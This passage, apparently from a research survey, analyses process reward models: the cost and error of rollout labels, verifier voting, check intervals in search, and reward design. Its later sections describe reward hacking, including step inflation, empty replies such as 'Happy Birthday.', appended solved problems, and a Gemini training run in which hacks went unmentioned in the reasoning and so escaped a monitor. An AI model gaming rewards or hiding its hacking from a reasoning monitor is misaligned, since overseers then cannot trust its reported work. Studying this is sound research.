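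To test the labels, Wang, Li and colleagues judged 160 steps of grade-school mathematics by hand. Hard labels matched their judgements 86% of the time with four rollouts, but accuracy fell as they added more. The reason is that one lucky rollout is enough for a good label. Suppose the completing model notices and repairs a particular mistake 5% of the time. The chance that the wrong step gets a good label is then

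$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^N$$

which is 19% for 4 rollouts, 56% for 16 and 96% for 64. Using few rollouts has the opposite risk on hard problems. If the model finishes a correct solution only 5% of the time, four rollouts will all fail 81% of the time, and the correct step will get a bad label. Soft labels don't have the first problem to the same degree, and theirs moved closer to the human judgements as $N$ grew. The PRMs that Wang, Li and colleagues trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

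Errors at this level still occur in recent work. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses rollouts to label the reasoning of models that write software tests. People corrected 46 of 450 step labels.

The number of rollouts needed to label a solution rises in proportion to its number of steps. When StepWiser's larger model marked its own steps, its solutions averaged about 7 steps, which would take about 110 rollouts at 16 per step. At the same rate, a solution with 10 steps takes 160 rollouts, and one with 150 steps takes 2,400.

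Longer reasoning also makes completions longer. Each rollout covers only the part of the solution after its starting step, so the average rollout is about half as long as the solution. Labeling one solution with 10 steps of 70 tokens takes 160 rollouts, or roughly 56,000 tokens. Labeling one with 150 steps of 30 tokens takes 2,400 rollouts, or about 5.4 million tokens, nearly a hundred times as many.

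### Searching for the first error

If only the first error matters, most of those rollouts are unnecessary. OmegaPRM, the method in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, finds the first error by binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer and samples rollouts from the midpoint. If any rollout succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If all fail, it searches the first half. It keeps halving the section being searched until only one step remains.

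Finding one step among $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ positions. At 16 rollouts per position, the savings are:

| Steps in the solution | Rollouts from every step | Rollouts with binary search |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 112 | 48 |
| 10 | 160 | 64 |
| 150 | 2,400 | 128 |

Halving the size of every step doubles the work of labelling them all, but adds only one check to a binary search for a single error.

OmegaPRM used 8 rollouts per position and stopped when the remaining stretch was shorter than a sixteenth of an average solution. It ignored sentences and line breaks, on the hypothesis that a PRM doesn't need steps that make sense by themselves. Its PRM helped Gemini Pro reach 69.4% on the MATH500 competition problems, compared with 67.6% for one trained on PRM800K and 67.2% for majority voting. All three figures measure the choice of a final answer from 64 samples, so they are weak evidence of whether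 a PRM trained on arbitrary cuts can locate errors.

The researchers also report that, with the same compute, OmegaPRM produced 75 times as many labels as running rollouts from every step did. Binary search over 16 pieces explains only a fourfold saving. Much of the rest presumably comes from storing the rollouts in a tree and searching them for further errors.

Binary search works only if rollouts can succeed before the first error and never after it. Models that correct themselves break that assumption. Suppose a model makes a slip at step 3 of a 16-step solution, repairs it at step 6 and makes a fatal mistake at step 12. Rollouts from step 8 often succeed, so the search discards the first half and reports step 12 instead of the first error at step 3. That may suit an overseer who only wants to know why the answer is wrong.

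The completing model can also repair an error that the original solution never fixes. If it repairs the error in 5% of its rollouts, at least one of eight rollouts will succeed 34% of the time, and the search will move past the error. At a repair rate of 20%, this happens 83% of the time. A successful repair spoils only one label when software labels every step separately, but in a binary search it sends all the later rollouts to the wrong half. Reasoning models that are good at catching their own mistakes are therefore poor completers for this method, even though they produce more right answers.

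### Why short steps disappear in the noise

Hard labels only show whether success is still possible. Some training methods estimate how much each step helped by taking the success rate after the step and subtracting the rate before it. This difference becomes much harder to estimate as steps shrink.

If the true success rate is $p$, an estimate from $k$ rollouts has a standard error, the typical size of its random error, of

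$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

With 16 rollouts and a true chance of success of $p = 1/2$, the estimated chance of success has a standard error of 0.125. A step's estimated contribution is the difference between the estimates before and after it, so its standard error is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.125$, or about 0.18. A step that raises the chance of success from 50% to 55% will therefore often look harmful.

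Measuring a change of size $d$ in the success rate with a standard error no larger than $d/2$ takes about $2/d^2$ rollouts at each boundary. If a passage raises the success rate by 20 percentage points and is treated as one step, it needs 50 rollouts at each boundary. If the same passage is split into ten equal steps that contribute 2 points each, it needs 5,000 at each boundary, or about 50,000 in total. Ten times as many steps therefore require roughly a thousand times as many rollouts, because the number of boundaries rises tenfold and the rollouts needed at each rise a hundredfold.

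That is the worst case, where progress is spread evenly over the passage. A decisive error concentrates the change in one place. If a single wrong multiplication drops the success rate from 50% to nearly zero, 16 rollouts on either side of it will usually reveal the drop, however short the step is. Rollouts can therefore locate decisive errors at a fine scale, but ranking small steps by how much each one helps would take many more of them.

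Varying the number of rollouts per step somewhat reduces the compute needed for labeling. The standard error of the estimated success rate is largest when success and failure are equally likely and shrinks as either becomes more certain, so using a fixed number wastes rollouts on clear cases. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) starts with 6 rollouts per step and allows up to 32.

Another remedy is to make the steps bigger again after measuring them. Yang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, merge neighbouring steps whose estimated contributions have the same sign. Let $S_m$ be the true success rate after step $m$ and $\epsilon_m$ the error in its estimate. When steps $a$ to $b$ become one, their combined contribution is

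$$(S_b - S_{a-1}) + (\epsilon_b - \epsilon_{a-1})$$

The errors at all the boundaries in between cancel out. One of their examples concerns a triangle with two sides of 5 and a base of 8. A passage that reached the right answer scored +0.125. The model then wrongly switched to a triangle with sides 5, 8 and 8 (−0.125) and later recovered (+0.625). These values are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that each estimate came from eight rollouts. If so, the first two changes amount to one completion each, and only the recovery is clearly larger than the noise.

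Merging steps cancels the errors in the estimates inside each merged step, but the errors at its two endpoints remain and are likely to exaggerate the change. A merged step ends where the estimates switch between rising and falling, so its endpoints tend to be estimates that are unusually high or low by chance.

### What a PRM learns from each kind of label

The value of a label depends on what a PRM can do after training on it. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on labels from rollouts, a language model judge, and people. They tested each version on finding the first error in a solution (ProcessBench) and on choosing among eight sampled answers.

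| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when choosing among 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, 8 per step | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for locating errors, despite using less than a third of the data, and rollout labels were worst. The order was reversed for choosing answers, but the differences were small, and majority voting, at 66.2%, beat all three kinds of label. Rollout labels measure how likely a step is to lead to a right answer, not whether the step is correct, so they suit a test that counts right answers.

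The gap also depends on problem difficulty. On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on rollout labels had the best ProcessBench score of the three (74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels). On the hardest olympiad set, it scored 19.8, compared with 44.3 for the PRM trained on human labels. It also passed only 54% of the correct solutions in that set, compared with 86% for the human-label PRM. This would be expected if many correct steps on hard problems had been labeled incorrect because the completing model couldn't finish the solution.

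The difference is clearest in solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data found the faulty step in 3.8% of these solutions, while one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. In several other teams' PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so these PRMs behaved much like outcome reward models even though they scored fine steps.

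Zhang and colleagues got better results by combining two automatic methods. They kept a solution only if the rollouts and the language-model judge gave the same location for the first error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter, and a PRM trained on them located errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Their released 7-billion-parameter PRM, which used the same filter, scored 73.5. The filter improves the labels but doesn't reduce the computation needed to produce them, because developers still have to run the rollouts and the judge on the 60% of solutions they discard.

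### Sixteen votes instead of sixteen rollouts

Rollouts also need an answer key, which doesn't exist for open-ended work. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) works without one by having the same language model verify a solution 16 times. Each verification gives a verdict on every step, and the majority verdict becomes the step's label. The method then randomly picks one verification that matches the majority on every step and uses it, including its written explanations, as a training example.

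A 150-step solution needs 16 verifications instead of 2,400 rollouts, and a 10-step solution also needs 16. Each verification is longer when there are more steps, because the verifier writes about every step, but the model doesn't have to re-solve the rest of the problem from each step boundary.

Rahman and colleagues checked the labels by judging 788 steps from 75 solutions themselves, without seeing the votes. A single verification matched their judgments on 76% of steps, and the majority vote of 16 verifications matched on 89%. If the verifications had made independent mistakes at the same rate on every step, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the verifier tends to repeat the same mistake on difficult steps, which more votes can't fix. Some of the disagreements may also come from the researchers' own errors.

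On ProcessBench, the PRM scored 67.5 when trained on majority labels, 63.9 when trained on single verifications, and 66.4 when trained on verifications by a model that had seen the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues think seeing the correct answer hurt because the verifier passed flawed steps when the final answer was right and rejected sound steps when it was wrong. The labels were also good enough to use as rewards in reinforcement learning, although some ways of rewarding steps could be gamed.

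Very fine steps would make it hard to select a verification that matches the majority on every step. If each verification has an independent 95% chance of matching at each step, it has a 60% chance of matching on all 10 steps of a short solution, so at least one of the 16 almost certainly will. For a 150-step solution, the chance that any of the 16 matches on every step is below 1%. Developers could still train on the majority verdicts alone, but they would lose the explanations. The solutions in the researchers' sample averaged about 10 steps, so the problem hardly arose.

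Proof assistants can also label steps, but with different kinds of errors. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each written step into Lean and marks it correct if Lean accepts the translation. One solution used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The translation named the relevant library lemma in a form that the installed version didn't accept, so a sound step was marked incorrect.

### How often to check during a search

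Labelling is mostly done once, but checking recurs whenever a verifier guides a model through a problem. At each step of beam search, the model writes several possible continuations, a PRM scores them, and the search keeps only the best. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes $N$ complete solutions and the verifier scores them at the end.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, join the two with a method called Variable Granularity Search. It divides text at blank lines into chunks and checks after every $g$ chunks. One round works as follows:

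1. The verifier scores all the candidates and keeps the best $B_1$.
2. The generator, the model that writes the solutions, extends each survivor by $g - 1$ chunks without branching.
3. The generator then writes $B_2$ alternative versions of the next chunk for each survivor, and these become the new candidates.

With $g = 1$ this is beam search, and when $g$ equals the length of a solution it amounts to best-of-N sampling. For a solution of $L$ chunks with $T$ tokens each, the total compute is

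$$C = 2B_1\,\frac{L}{g}\,\Big[\,T\,(g - 1 + B_2)\,P_g + \alpha\, B_2\, P_v\Big]$$

where $P_g$ and $P_v$ are the numbers of parameters in the generator and the verifier, and $\alpha$ depends on how the verifier works. The first term inside the brackets is the cost of writing and the second the cost of checking.

With $B_2 = 4$, checking every chunk means writing four chunks and making four checks for each chunk of progress. Checking every third chunk reduces this to two chunks and about 1.3 checks. Most of the compute saved comes from writing fewer alternatives that the search will discard. The calculations set $\alpha$ to 1, which counts each check as processing a single token. With 50-token chunks, a 7-billion-parameter generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, checking then takes less than 1% of the compute. Counting every token the verifier reads in each new chunk would raise that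 share to about 18%.

The best interval depended on the generator. On MATH500, accuracy peaked at these settings:

| Generator | Verifier | Best interval between checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (strong) | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 chunks |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (medium) | 7 billion parameters | 2 chunks |
| Llama-3.2-3B, without mathematical training (weak) | 1.5 billion parameters | 1 chunk |

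For the strong generator, checking every third chunk raised peak accuracy by about 4 percentage points over checking every chunk. It also reached 88% accuracy with a quarter of the compute that beam search needed for 87.5%. A strong model can write several sound chunks in a row, so frequent checks mostly confirm correct work. Chen and colleagues found that, for one small PRM, more than half of the score changes over two chunks were smaller than 1% of the score range.

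Checking every chunk was safer with little compute because it abandoned bad starts early, but sparser checking usually did better with more compute. A large verifier checking every second chunk also beat a small one checking every chunk, but only at high compute budgets. Using the saved compute for a better verifier worked better than using it for more branches.

Chen and colleagues measured the longest interval between checks that kept at least 95% of the accuracy of checking every chunk, and found that it generally shrank as problems got harder. The exception was AIME, the hardest set they used, where less frequent checking tended to work better at medium and high budgets for all three pairs of models. They suggest that a broader search helps more on these problems, or that the PRM's scores are less reliable on them.

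They then used a separate set of problems to choose the interval for each difficulty and budget. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 for the strong generator, and compute as a share of what beam search used.

| Solutions sampled | Beam search | Best-of-N | Chosen interval | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.0% | 87.6% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 128 | 89.3% | 87.4% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 256 | 88.8% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 59% |

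A variant of beam search that keeps its candidates more diverse reached 89.2% to 89.7% accuracy, within one percentage point of the accuracy with the chosen intervals. That is a difference of at most five problems out of 500, so the saving in compute is better established than the gain in accuracy.

### Do larger budgets favour finer or coarser checking?

Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about budgets in a theoretical paper, *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*. The main theorem of their framework, GRACE, is that coarse checking is best below a certain budget and fine checking is best above it.

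Let $f$ be the fineness of checking, from 0 (only the complete solution) to 1 (every step). Finer checks cost more, so a budget $C$ pays for fewer candidate solutions:

$$N(f) = \frac{C}{C_{\text{gen}} + c_0 + c_1 f}$$

Here $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the work needed to write one solution, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ determine the work needed to check it. The framework assumes that the verifier's accuracy strictly increases with $f$. The best fineness balances better selection against having fewer candidates to select from.

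The published formula for success doesn't express that balance properly. If $\delta$ is the chance that one candidate is right and $P_{\text{sel}}$ the chance that the verifier picks a right one, it reads

$$F = 1 - (1-\delta)^N (1 - P_{\text{sel}})$$

With a single candidate, $\delta = 0.5$ and $P_{\text{sel}} = 0.9$, this gives 0.95, although the only candidate is right just half the time. Taken literally, the formula would even favour coarse checking at large budgets, since extra candidates eventually outweigh any improvement short of perfect selection. A success needs both a right candidate and a right choice, which suggests

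$$F = \big[1 - (1-\delta)^N\big]\, P_{\text{sel}}$$

This version supports the paper's intuition. Once the budget is large enough that some candidate is almost certainly right, more candidates add little, and the outcome depends on the verifier's accuracy. The framework assumes this accuracy is highest when $f = 1$, so a large budget should go to the finest checks.

That assumption produces the disagreement with Chen and colleagues. If accuracy doesn't change with step size, coarse checking is always better because it leaves more compute for generating candidates. If accuracy peaks when the verifier sees two or three chunks at a time, then with a large budget it is best to check two or three chunks at a time. Such a peak would fit the results for the stronger generators. It is also plausible because a blank-line chunk may contain half an argument, and a score given halfway through may predict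 little about the end. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that PRM scores were poor estimates of the chance of success and became less reliable deeper into a solution. Of the tree-search methods it compared, the one with the best average rank used only the scores of finished solutions.

The two papers also test different procedures. GRACE's algorithm completes every solution before scoring it, so finer checking can't stop a bad solution early. In Variable Granularity Search, $g$ controls how often the search prunes and branches as well as how often it checks. Frequent checks there add a risk, since one low score can permanently discard a good solution.

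Krasniqi and colleagues' own results don't show the predicted switch. They compared best-of-N sampling, scored by an outcome reward model, with beam search guided by a PRM on MATH500:

| Problems | Candidates | Outcome reward model | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| Easy | 32 | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Hard | 4 | 41.2% | 43.8% |
| Hard | 32 | 55.4% | 63.1% |

The paper's text states that the PRM wins on both easy and hard problems at the high budget, but it actually loses on easy problems at both budgets. The winner depends on difficulty, not budget, which agrees with most of what Chen and colleagues found. On hard problems, though, the PRM's lead grew from 2.6 to 7.7 points as the budget rose, as we would expect from the theorem. The outcome reward model and the PRM are different models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of step size from that of verifier quality.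 Neither paper reports how one verifier's accuracy changes when the same solutions are split into larger or smaller steps, a measurement that could settle the question.

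## How do models game rewards that are paid by the step?

Using a verifier's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the solutions, while using the verifier to guide a search doesn't. During reinforcement learning, the model may learn reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend.

A model can raise its reward by dividing the same reasoning into more steps (step inflation) or fewer steps (step reduction). The survey by Liu and colleagues and another, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), report that some trained models pad their solutions with correct but needless steps, while others write almost no steps. The formula that turns step scores into a reward largely determines which of these happens.

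### One solution under three formulas

Suppose a solution has four steps, one of them wrong, and a verifier scores each right step +1 and each wrong step −1. The reward could be the sum of the scores, the share of steps that are right, or the lowest score.

| How the solution is cut | Verdicts | Sum | Share right | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 3 right, 1 wrong | 2 | 0.75 | −1 |
| Right steps split into nineteen | 19 right, 1 wrong | 18 | 0.95 | −1 |
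| Wrong step merged with a right one, error caught | 2 right, 1 wrong | 1 | 0.67 | −1 |
| Wrong step merged with a right one, error missed | 3 right | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| Everything in one step, error missed | 1 right | 1 | 1 | +1 |

Splitting the correct steps multiplies the sum by nine and brings the share close to 1, although the reasoning is the same and still contains the error. The minimum stays at −1 however finely the model splits its correct steps. It rises only if the verifier no longer detects the error, which can happen when the model merges steps.

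Taking the minimum step reward also favours solutions with fewer steps when there is no error to hide, because each step is another chance of a false alarm. If each step has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a fully correct solution keeps its minimum of +1 with probability 0.92 if it has four steps and 0.67 if it has twenty.

The scale of the scores also affects how a model can game them. If correct steps score 0 and wrong ones −1, the sum counts only errors, so splitting correct steps doesn't raise it. If most steps score below zero, a model can raise the sum by writing fewer steps.

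### Why changes in value add up to the same total

A reward for progress avoids these effects if it counts losses as well as gains. Let $V_0$ be the estimated chance of success before the first step and $V_k$ the estimate after step $k$. If each step earns the change in the estimate, the total over $n$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (V_k - V_{k-1}) = V_n - V_0$$

Each intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is the last estimate minus the first. In the four-step solution, the estimates might start at 0.5, rise to 0.6 and 0.7, drop to 0.1 at the wrong third step and stay there. The total is −0.4 whether the model splits the same text into one step or twenty. Padding the solution by restating a result adds no reward, because it doesn't change the chance of success.

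Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a more general result in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. They considered an extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ of the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Over $n$ steps, the discounted total is $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. If finished solutions have a potential of zero, this equals $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the model writes. The extra reward can therefore speed up learning, but it can't change which behaviour is best. They also showed that no other form of extra reward guarantees this in every environment.

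A per-step discount can give a model an incentive to merge steps. If $\gamma$ is 0.95, a right answer is worth 0.81 after four steps but only 0.36 after twenty. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes this incentive.

*SPPD* (2025) derives a step reward with two parts, each of which adds up to the same total wherever the step boundaries fall. One is the difference between the value estimates at the two ends of a step. The other is a multiple of the logarithm of how much more likely the step is under the best policy than under a reference model. The total of these logarithms doesn't change because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

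### Why paying only for gains fails

If a reward counts gains in the estimate but ignores losses, the two no longer cancel. A model could make a mistake that lowers the estimate from 0.7 to 0.1, then correct it and bring the estimate back to 0.7. The changes add up to zero, but the model earns 0.6 for the correction and can repeat the process for more. The 1999 paper describes a simulated bicycle whose learning program earned reward for riding towards a goal and lost none for riding away. The program learned to ride in small circles near the start.

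Random error in the estimates produces gains even without deliberate detours. If each estimate uses 16 rollouts, the true chance of success is one half, and negative changes count as zero, a step that makes no progress receives about 0.07 on average. A hundred such steps receive about 7 in total, although real progress can add at most 1.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* handles this by paying only for improvements on the best value so far. Its measure $\ell_k$ is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the correct answer after step $k$, and the reward is

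$$\Delta_k = \max\Big(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\Big)$$

These rewards add up to the highest value reached minus the starting value, so a drop in value followed by a recovery earns nothing. Where the steps are divided still affects the total, because a boundary that falls on a brief peak raises it. A model also keeps the rewards it has earned if its reasoning later goes wrong, which is one reason to count step rewards only when the final answer is right, as this method does.

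If the reward for each step is only the change in estimated value, a model isn't penalised for needless checking after it has solved the problem. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) therefore rewards steps that raise the estimate and penalises steps that lower it, and also reduces the credit for a right answer on steps written after the estimate has levelled off.

### What happens when every approved step pays

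Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, gave an early demonstration of step inflation. They trained Qwen2-1.5B on competition mathematics, adding the sum of a PRM's step scores to the reward for a correct answer. Each score was between 0 and 1, so every extra step increased the reward.

When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula" without doing either, and these scored above 0.9. It then wrote steps of a single word or emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total reward was 146.42. A right answer was worth 5 in these experiments, so 39 meaningless steps at 0.13 each would add up to more.

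Gao and colleagues tested two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from every score $r_k$ and caps the result at zero, giving $\min(r_k - \eta,\, 0)$. Steps that score at least $\eta$ get no reward, and steps that score lower get a negative one. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's own, giving $r_k - r_{k+1}$. It drops the last step's score, so that step gets only the reward for the final answer. The step rewards then add up to the first step's score, which is at most 1.

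| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| With summed step scores | 11.2% (after one pass through the data) |
| With Clip | 30.3% |
| With Delta | 30.7% |
| With both | 31.4% |

The remedies prevented the collapse, but the best of them beat training on right answers alone by less than one percentage point. Clip also leaves the model a reason to merge steps, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a penalty. Under Delta, the total reward from any step onwards is that step's score plus the reward for the answer. A safe, empty step can therefore still get more reward than a risky, useful one, although repeating empty steps no longer multiplies the reward.

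More familiar corrections, such as a fixed penalty per step and an adjustment for length, were less reliable. In tests on artificially padded solutions, both could still give repetition a higher score than the correct original.

Negative scores for wrong steps don't make summing safe either. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5 models. With summed scores, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training.

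One of their training examples shows how this happened. A nine-step solution began with three steps of planning, which scored well. Four of the six steps that did the actual work scored below zero. Training credited each step with the sum of its own score and all the later ones:

| Part of the solution | Summed credit for each step |
|---|---|
| Planning | 2.54, 1.57, 0.82 |
| Solving | −0.17, −1.07, −0.54, −1.24, −0.54, −0.32 |

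The update therefore made planning more likely and solving less likely. Plans are easy to get right because they contain few claims. A model trained this way learned to write plans and stop. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12, it wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to use and never put in the numbers.

### How averaging leads to step inflation

Dividing the reward by the number of steps limits the total reward but does not limit the incentive to split steps. In the *ScalePRM* experiments, Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to put each step inside tags, then compared four rewards based on the same verifier. The verifier gave a verdict on each step with an explanation, then a final verdict, $y$, on the whole solution, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In the table, $n$ is the number of steps, $k$ is the number the verifier approved,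 and $c_j$ is +1 or −1 for step $j$. Accuracy is the average over three sets of competition problems.

| Reward | How it works | Accuracy | How models gamed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-aware | $y$ | 41.1% | Appended a different, solved problem |
| Step-augmented | $0.4\,k/n + 0.6\,y$ | Lowest of the four | Step inflation |
| Selective advantage | Uses $y$, but only on steps whose verdicts agree with it | 44.0% | Step inflation |
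| Global step-reward | Mixes $y$ with $c_j/n$ for each step | 41.2% | Step reduction |

Training on answers from an answer key gave 38%. The process-aware reward did well even though it used only the verifier's final verdict, given after checking every step.

Under the step-augmented reward, splitting the correct steps in the four-step example raises the share of approved steps from 0.75 to 0.95. This adds 0.08 to the reward, compared with 0.6 for a favourable verdict. The training algorithm, GRPO, divides the differences in reward among 16 solutions to the same problem by their standard deviation. If all 16 get the same verdict, their rewards differ only because of the share of approved steps, and the division makes even tiny differences affect training about as strongly as differences in verdict would. On problems that the model always solves, it would learn only to raise that share.

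In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, the model had to find the sum of the number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. It solved the problem in 19 steps after 80 training updates and in 39 steps after 270. The longer solution included separate steps to state that 17 and 97 were numbers in base $b$. Both solutions reached the right answer, 70.

The selective advantage method was meant to avoid rewarding wrong steps in successful solutions and penalising right steps in failed ones. An advantage is how much a solution's reward exceeds those of the other attempts, and training makes text with a positive advantage more likely. The method keeps a positive advantage only on steps marked right and a negative one only on steps marked wrong. The verifier judged long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps wrong. As a result, nearly every step of a long solution is rewarded if the solution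 succeeds, and few are penalised if it fails. The number of steps kept growing during training.

Rahman and colleagues mention step penalties as a way to control this behaviour but don't give a formula for them. This makes it hard to tell how much of the 44.0% depends on the selective advantage and how much on a well-chosen penalty.

### Why some models put everything into one step

Step reduction can result from the baseline, the typical reward that training subtracts before deciding whether a solution did well. Cheng and colleagues found this when they subtracted the average reward per step in other solutions to the same problem. If a solution's step rewards add up to $R$, it has $n$ steps and the average elsewhere is $b$, the result is

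$$R - n\,b$$

With $R = 0.6$ and $b = 0.1$, a one-step solution gets 0.5 and a ten-step solution gets −0.4, although both earned the same reward. If $b$ were negative, the bias would favour more steps.

The researchers' software started a new step at every blank line, so the model stopped writing blank lines. In one solution, the model calculated the median $QM$ of a triangle in which $PQ$ and $QR$ are both 34 and $PR$ is 32. It placed $Q$ at the origin and $R$ at (32, 0), which makes $QR$ 32, and got √545 instead of the correct answer, 30. The mistake and everything that followed from it formed a single step, so the process reward model could give them only one score. The researchers fixed the bias with a baseline that doesn't grow with the number of steps.

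The global step-reward in *ScalePRM* has a similar bias, which comes from subtracting the average over all steps in all solutions. Before that subtraction, each approved step in a solution of $n$ steps earns $1/n$. Rahman and colleagues attribute the collapse to this dilution, since a single step earns 1 while each of ten earns only a tenth. But ten tenths also add up to 1, so dilution alone wouldn't favour the single step.

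Suppose a group contains two fully correct solutions, one with a single step and one with ten, and each solution's step rewards add up to 1. The eleven step rewards average 2/11, or about 0.18. Subtracting this average from every step reward leaves the one-step solution with a total of 0.82 and the ten-step solution with −0.82. Training would encourage the first and discourage the second, even though the verifier approved every step in both.

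Without step penalties, the models learned to put whole solutions inside one pair of tags. The verifier still split the contents into parts, but it typically approved the first part. That was enough to earn the full step reward, so later errors no longer affected it.

### Paying for the worst step

Cheng and colleagues' main remedy, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

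$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one shares its score, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get nothing. In practice, the researchers give each score a weight and then add up the results as usual:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The temperature $T$ controls how closely the total follows the true minimum. At $T = 1$, the four-step example has a total of −0.42, but splitting its right steps into nineteen raises the total to +0.44, because the right steps have small weights that together outweigh the wrong step. At $T = 0.1$, the value used in the main experiments, both totals are −1 to several decimal places. A softened minimum is therefore safe from step inflation only if it is close to the true minimum.

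The minimum made training much more stable. The table gives average accuracy on the same five tests, calculated from the published scores. For the last column, training also rewarded right answers to about 800 of the 8,000 problems.

| Model | Before training | Right answers only | PRM only | PRM and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
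| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The published average for the PRM alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is 49.3%, but the five scores it is based on average 48.3%. Adding answers raised the same model's average by 5 points, almost entirely because accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5% on AMC23, a set of about 40 problems. The gains of 2 to 3 points on the other two models are probably a better guide to the effect of adding answers.

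These figures describe the best version saved during training, which matters because training on the PRM alone eventually failed in every run. In the run that Cheng and colleagues plotted, the failure began at update 270. The PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing.

This failure occurs because the PRM scores each step using only the problem and the text so far, with no information about whether a solution will follow. A polite remark contains no error, and if it is the only step, its score is also the minimum step score. No rule for combining step scores can fix this, because there is only one score. Providing the right answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable, because an empty reply to one of those problems earns no reward for correctness.

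The PRM's scores didn't help when the researchers doubled their weight. That run collapsed at update 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive solutions that reached right answers. The answer checker had marked these solutions correct, so training reinforced the repetition. Counting such solutions as wrong made little difference, because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector couldn't match.

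The process-aware reward in *ScalePRM* had a similar weakness. One solution got a walking problem wrong, then added a second problem, multiplying a matrix by a number, and solved it correctly. The verifier gave the solution 1.0, apparently because it scored the added problem instead of the original. Without rules on format, training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by allowing exactly one answer and no text after it.

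### Changing the words instead of the boundaries

A model can also avoid a penalty by rewording a step, without splitting or merging any steps. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, such as exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and wasn't part of any released model.

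Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives these changes over the course of training:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the solutions were getting worse. If the number of hacks rose in line with the features associated with them, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell by only about 10%. Hacking-related terms fell by 61%, so counting them would have exaggerated even the decline in openly mentioned hacks.

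In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the conclusion that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

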